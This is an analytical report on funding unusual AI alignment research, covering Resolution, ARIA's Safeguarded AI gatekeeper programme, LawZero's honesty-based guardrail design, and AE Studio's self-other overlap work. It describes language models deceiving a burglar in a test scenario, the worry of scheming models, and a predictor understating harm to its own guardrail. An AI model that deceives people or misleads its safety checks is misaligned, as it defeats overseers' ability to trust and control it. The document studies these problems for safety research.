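Coefficient Giving has tried two quite different ways of widening the field. Its 2025 technical call covered a broad range of research areas and had a $40 million budget, which shows what it was willing to fund. Judging the call would require knowing how the awards were divided among those areas and what the recipients found.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving made a single grant four times as large, to Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, with another $52 million depending on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

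Resolution will combine theory with experiments. One of its aims is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training procedure approaches a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour as training time and data increase. Such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to produce one for them. It plans to prove results under simplified assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

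The founders want several kinds of theory in one organisation because each may fill gaps in the others. For example, game theory might show that debate is safe once both AI debaters have found their best strategies. That result would be useless if ordinary training never led the debaters to those strategies, and learning theory could help establish whether it does.

Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time equivalents within two years, which could rival the total Arb Research gives for eight theoretical agendas. But some of its staff already did this kind of work at AISI or Timaeus, so hiring them doesn't add anyone to the field. Money alone won't quickly fix the shortage of experienced researchers. Resolution acknowledges the shortage, and says that its own recruiting may make it worse and that it does not plan to train people at the start of their careers.

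If AI can do more of the proving, a small group of theorists can pursue more ideas. Resolution plans to automate much of its research, and cites recent progress in mathematics, including an AI system's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture. But the hardest part may be choosing what to prove, and Resolution's founders say they aren't confident that automation will work in time.

The grant also puts a whole portfolio in one organisation, with one initial funder. Each research director will have substantial freedom over hiring and direction, but all will report to Irving. This makes it easier to combine ideas, but one mistaken judgement could affect the whole portfolio. A small budget for grants to outside researchers will reduce that risk only slightly.

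### Safeguarded AI: a programme that changed course

The British research agency ARIA has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, one of the largest investments in safety by design. The original plan, from early 2024, was to build a "gatekeeper" around powerful AI. People would first write a mathematical model of the part of the world that the AI could affect, along with a specification of what must not happen there. The AI would then have to prove that its actions met the specification. An AI running a power grid, for instance, might have to prove that its plan kept the chance of a blackout below a set limit. Such a proof can be quick to check even if it was hard to find, but its reliability depends on how accurately the model describes the grid.

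ARIA changed its plan for the Safeguarded AI programme because AI progressed faster than expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says he stopped a competition for machine-learning teams shortly before applications closed. He had come to think that he would probably select nobody, because commercial models would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann says that ARIA moved the £18 million intended for that work into mathematical tools.

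The agency also dropped a planned second phase of applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity its priority, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. First-phase projects will run to their scheduled end. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

Dalrymple's explanation is unusually direct evidence that the pace of AI can redirect a slow research programme. He said that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations. Because he expected less time before AI changes society, he wanted to have an effect sooner, and he chose information technology partly for its faster feedback loops. He was responding to the models' capabilities, though frequent releases gave him regular evidence of them.

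Part of the change was sensible, because £18 million is better spent on work that companies won't do anyway. The other part is a retreat from the original goal. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Proving that a firewall has no flaws protects a power station from attackers, including AI systems, but it doesn't make an AI pursue the goals its developers intended. On a narrow definition of alignment, some of the money therefore no longer funds alignment research.

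ARIA still funds a good deal of theory. Its *Funded projects* lists active work on the mathematics of combining models, on probability and on certificates for neural networks. It marks other projects as closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's on the learning-theoretic agenda. The contract may simply have ended on time, but the end of one grant could matter to such a small agenda.

The programme has produced some intermediate results. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, then built mathematical models of the processes involved. This usefully tests whether the method suits real problems, but it doesn't show that a gatekeeper could contain an AI much more capable than its designers.

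### LawZero and Scientist AI

LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, has attracted much more public money. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that it had raised just over US$35 million by that August. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it C$300 million, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026), though LawZero’s announcement (LawZero, 2026) says "up to" that amount. LawZero plans to expand its research team, open an office in Berlin and secure computing infrastructure in Canada.

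Canada's AI minister described the money as an investment in the country's own AI capacity. Governments can therefore support an unusual approach for reasons that have little to do with variety in research. Such support may not reach the next neglected approach if it has no famous founder or national industry to promote.

LawZero's most substantial result so far is theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that an AI trained in a certain way is unlikely to become dangerous through hidden goals of its own. The design has three stages.

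The first changes the training data. A language model trained on ordinary text may learn to imitate the aims of the people who wrote it. The new system would instead record most text as something somebody said, so "The bridge is safe" would become a note that a particular engineer claimed this on a particular date. Only direct measurements, completed calculations, proofs and hypotheses under investigation would appear as plain statements about the world.

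In the second stage, developers train a predictor to estimate how likely a statement is to be true given the evidence, and never reward it for what happens after someone uses a prediction. RLHF does nearly the opposite, because it rewards answers for their effect on the person judging them.

The third stage is a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates the probability of harm if it answers and if it stays silent. It withholds the answer when:

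log-odds(harm if it answers) − log-odds(harm if it stays silent) > α

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and α is a limit that the designers choose. If answering raises the chance of harm from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the log-odds rise by about 0.69. If α is 0.5, the system would stay silent.

The predictor might give its own guardrail falsely low estimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that training does not encourage this. As a rough illustration, if a disaster required 20 independent errors, each with a one in ten chance, its probability would be one in 10²⁰. But if one misleading pattern could cause all the errors at once, the disaster would be far more likely. The proof therefore depends on assumptions about how rare dangerous predictors are and how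 training behaves.

The argument also has practical gaps. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for relabelling the data but don't give a finished algorithm, and their result doesn't cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A theory with explicit assumptions is a real achievement for an organisation barely a year old, and other researchers can now challenge those assumptions. Nobody yet knows whether the system can be built at a competitive cost. The Alignment Project is paying LawZero to work on the relabelling, among other things, so the two programmes are not fully separate.

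### AE Studio and self-other overlap

AE Studio built its alignment research agenda around neglected approaches. The company had used profits from consulting to work on brain–computer interfaces, and it then applied the same strategy of backing unlikely projects to alignment. In 2023 it listed ten ideas, three of which involved brain–computer interfaces, such as using them to make alignment researchers more capable. Others included provably safe software, persuading governments to fund alignment, and copying the mechanisms behind human empathy.

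Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that the equivalent of about 15 people work full-time on the agenda. They look for methods with a "negative alignment tax", which make a model both safer and more capable. Developers would have good reason to adopt such methods, so this search could avoid the commercial barrier facing methods that make models slower or weaker. But it will miss valuable methods of that kind, which companies are least likely to fund.

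The best-known result is self-other overlap, which grew out of the idea about empathy. Neuroscientists have found that some of the same brain activity occurs when people feel pain and when they see others in pain. AE Studio's researchers reasoned that deception requires a model to treat itself and the person it deceives differently, so they tried to reduce that difference inside the network.

They wrote pairs of prompts that were nearly identical, except that one was about the model and the other about someone else. For each pair they recorded the network's internal activity and adjusted the network to reduce:

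‖a(self) − a(other)‖²

Here a(self) and a(other) are the lists of numbers that the two prompts produce at a chosen layer. The training uses no examples of honest or deceptive answers and does not reward honesty.

To test the result, the researchers told a model that a burglar wanted to steal something. One room held a cheap object, and another held an expensive one that the model was supposed to protect. The burglar then asked which room to enter, and an answer counted as deceptive if it sent him to the room with the cheap object. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, the December 2024 paper by Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, gives results for three models.

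| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion parameters | 100% | 2.7% |

General performance did not fall in the smallest model and fell slightly in the other two. The researchers also reduced deceptive behaviour in simple simulated agents trained by reinforcement learning. These large effects came from a method that needs modest resources and that few people had considered, and they are good evidence that the idea deserved a trial.

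They are much weaker evidence that the method would stop a scheming AI. The models deceived Bob because the story gave them a reason to, but the serious worry is a model that acquires its own reasons during training. The training prompts were also about stealing objects from rooms, so a model might have learned something narrower than honesty, such as naming the valuable object whenever anyone asks. Tests on very different kinds of deception would help show whether it had learned honesty or something narrower.

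The theory also has a difficulty, because a useful assistant must keep track of what it knows and the user does not, and must sometimes keep a secret. Training that preserves the self-other distinctions the model needs for this work may also preserve the ones that deception needs, while training that removes them may make the model worse at ordinary tasks. A developer also may not want the model to answer Bob honestly, since refusing to help a burglar would be better than directing him to the valuables.

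Even the best result leaves a failure rate too high for dangerous situations. If a model deceives people in 2.7 per cent of independent cases, it has about a 75 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 50 cases. The method could still be useful alongside other methods if it fails in different cases from them, but the burglar test doesn't measure whether it does.

The other two papers Shallow Review lists for the agenda are about the mathematics of language models' internal activity and models' reports of subjective experience. None of the three is about brain–computer interfaces. AE Studio has turned at least one of its ten ideas into a method others can test, but its published work, like much of the field, has moved towards experiments on language models.

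### Looking for unusual researchers

Other programmes started with people instead of ideas. Refine, which the London company Conjecture ran in 2022, gave a small group of newcomers three months to develop their own alignment agendas. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, places researchers from subjects such as biology, physics and the social sciences with mentors in alignment. Nora Ammann founded it before she joined Safeguarded AI.

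Both programmes wanted applicants from a wide range of backgrounds, and Refine's organisers reported that both had partly failed to find them. Refine did not run again. Advice to students may have made such applicants harder to find. Careers guidance described only the existing agendas, so someone in the effective altruism movement without training in mathematics or machine learning could easily conclude that technical alignment had no place for them.

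PIBBSS has a clearer success in Adam Shai, a neuroscientist whose early work it supported. Shai used ideas from physics to study how language models represent uncertainty, and went on to co-found Simplex, one of the newer interpretability groups. His case shows that an outsider can bring in a new method, but we can't tell from one example how often fellowships lead to new methods, or whether Shai would have found another way into the field.

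The Alignment Project drew applications from 466 institutions, which suggests that the shortage depends partly on where funders look and what they offer. An established economist may accept a large grant to work on a problem stated in economic terms but have no interest in a three-month fellowship far from home. However, applications are easier to attract than lasting commitment, and nobody yet knows how many of the 60 teams will still work on alignment after the funding ends.

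### A funding design that could be evaluated

None of these programmes has a comparison group, so even good results would leave doubt about whether the funding caused them. A partial lottery, in which reviewers reject weak or dangerous proposals and the funder chooses at random among the rest, would help. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used this method for some exploratory grants since 2013. Because chance decides who wins, later differences between winners and losers should mostly be due to the funding.

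Suppose all 101 proposals shortlisted for the Alignment Project had been good enough to fund, and AISI had chosen the 60 it funded at random. If 40 per cent of the funded proposals and 20 per cent of the 41 rejected ones later produced a result that other researchers used, a standard statistical test would detect the difference only a little more than half the time. Two rounds of the same size would raise that to about 86 per cent. If some rejected applicants found funding elsewhere, the difference would be smaller and harder to detect.

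Such a lottery would measure whether grants help the people who receive them. To test whether deliberately funding a variety of approaches helps, the funder could randomly divide the acceptable proposals into two pools with equal budgets. In one, it would fund the proposals with the highest average scores. In the other, it would favour approaches that few researchers work on, or proposals that some reviewers loved and others disliked.

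The funder would need to decide in advance what counts as success, and choose judges who don't know which pool each project came from. A useful measure for a safety method is how many failures of existing methods it catches. If current defences miss 100 of 1,000 attacks, a new defence that stops 40 of those 100 adds more than one that stops more attacks overall but only 10 of those 100. Theory needs a different measure, such as whether other researchers use a result in their own proofs or experiments.

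It is harder to settle when to judge the projects. Judging every project after a year would favour quick ones and recreate the problem, but a funder who expects very capable AI soon can't wait a decade for an answer. One compromise is to guarantee every project several years of funding, record early results after two years without using them to end grants, and make the main comparison after five.
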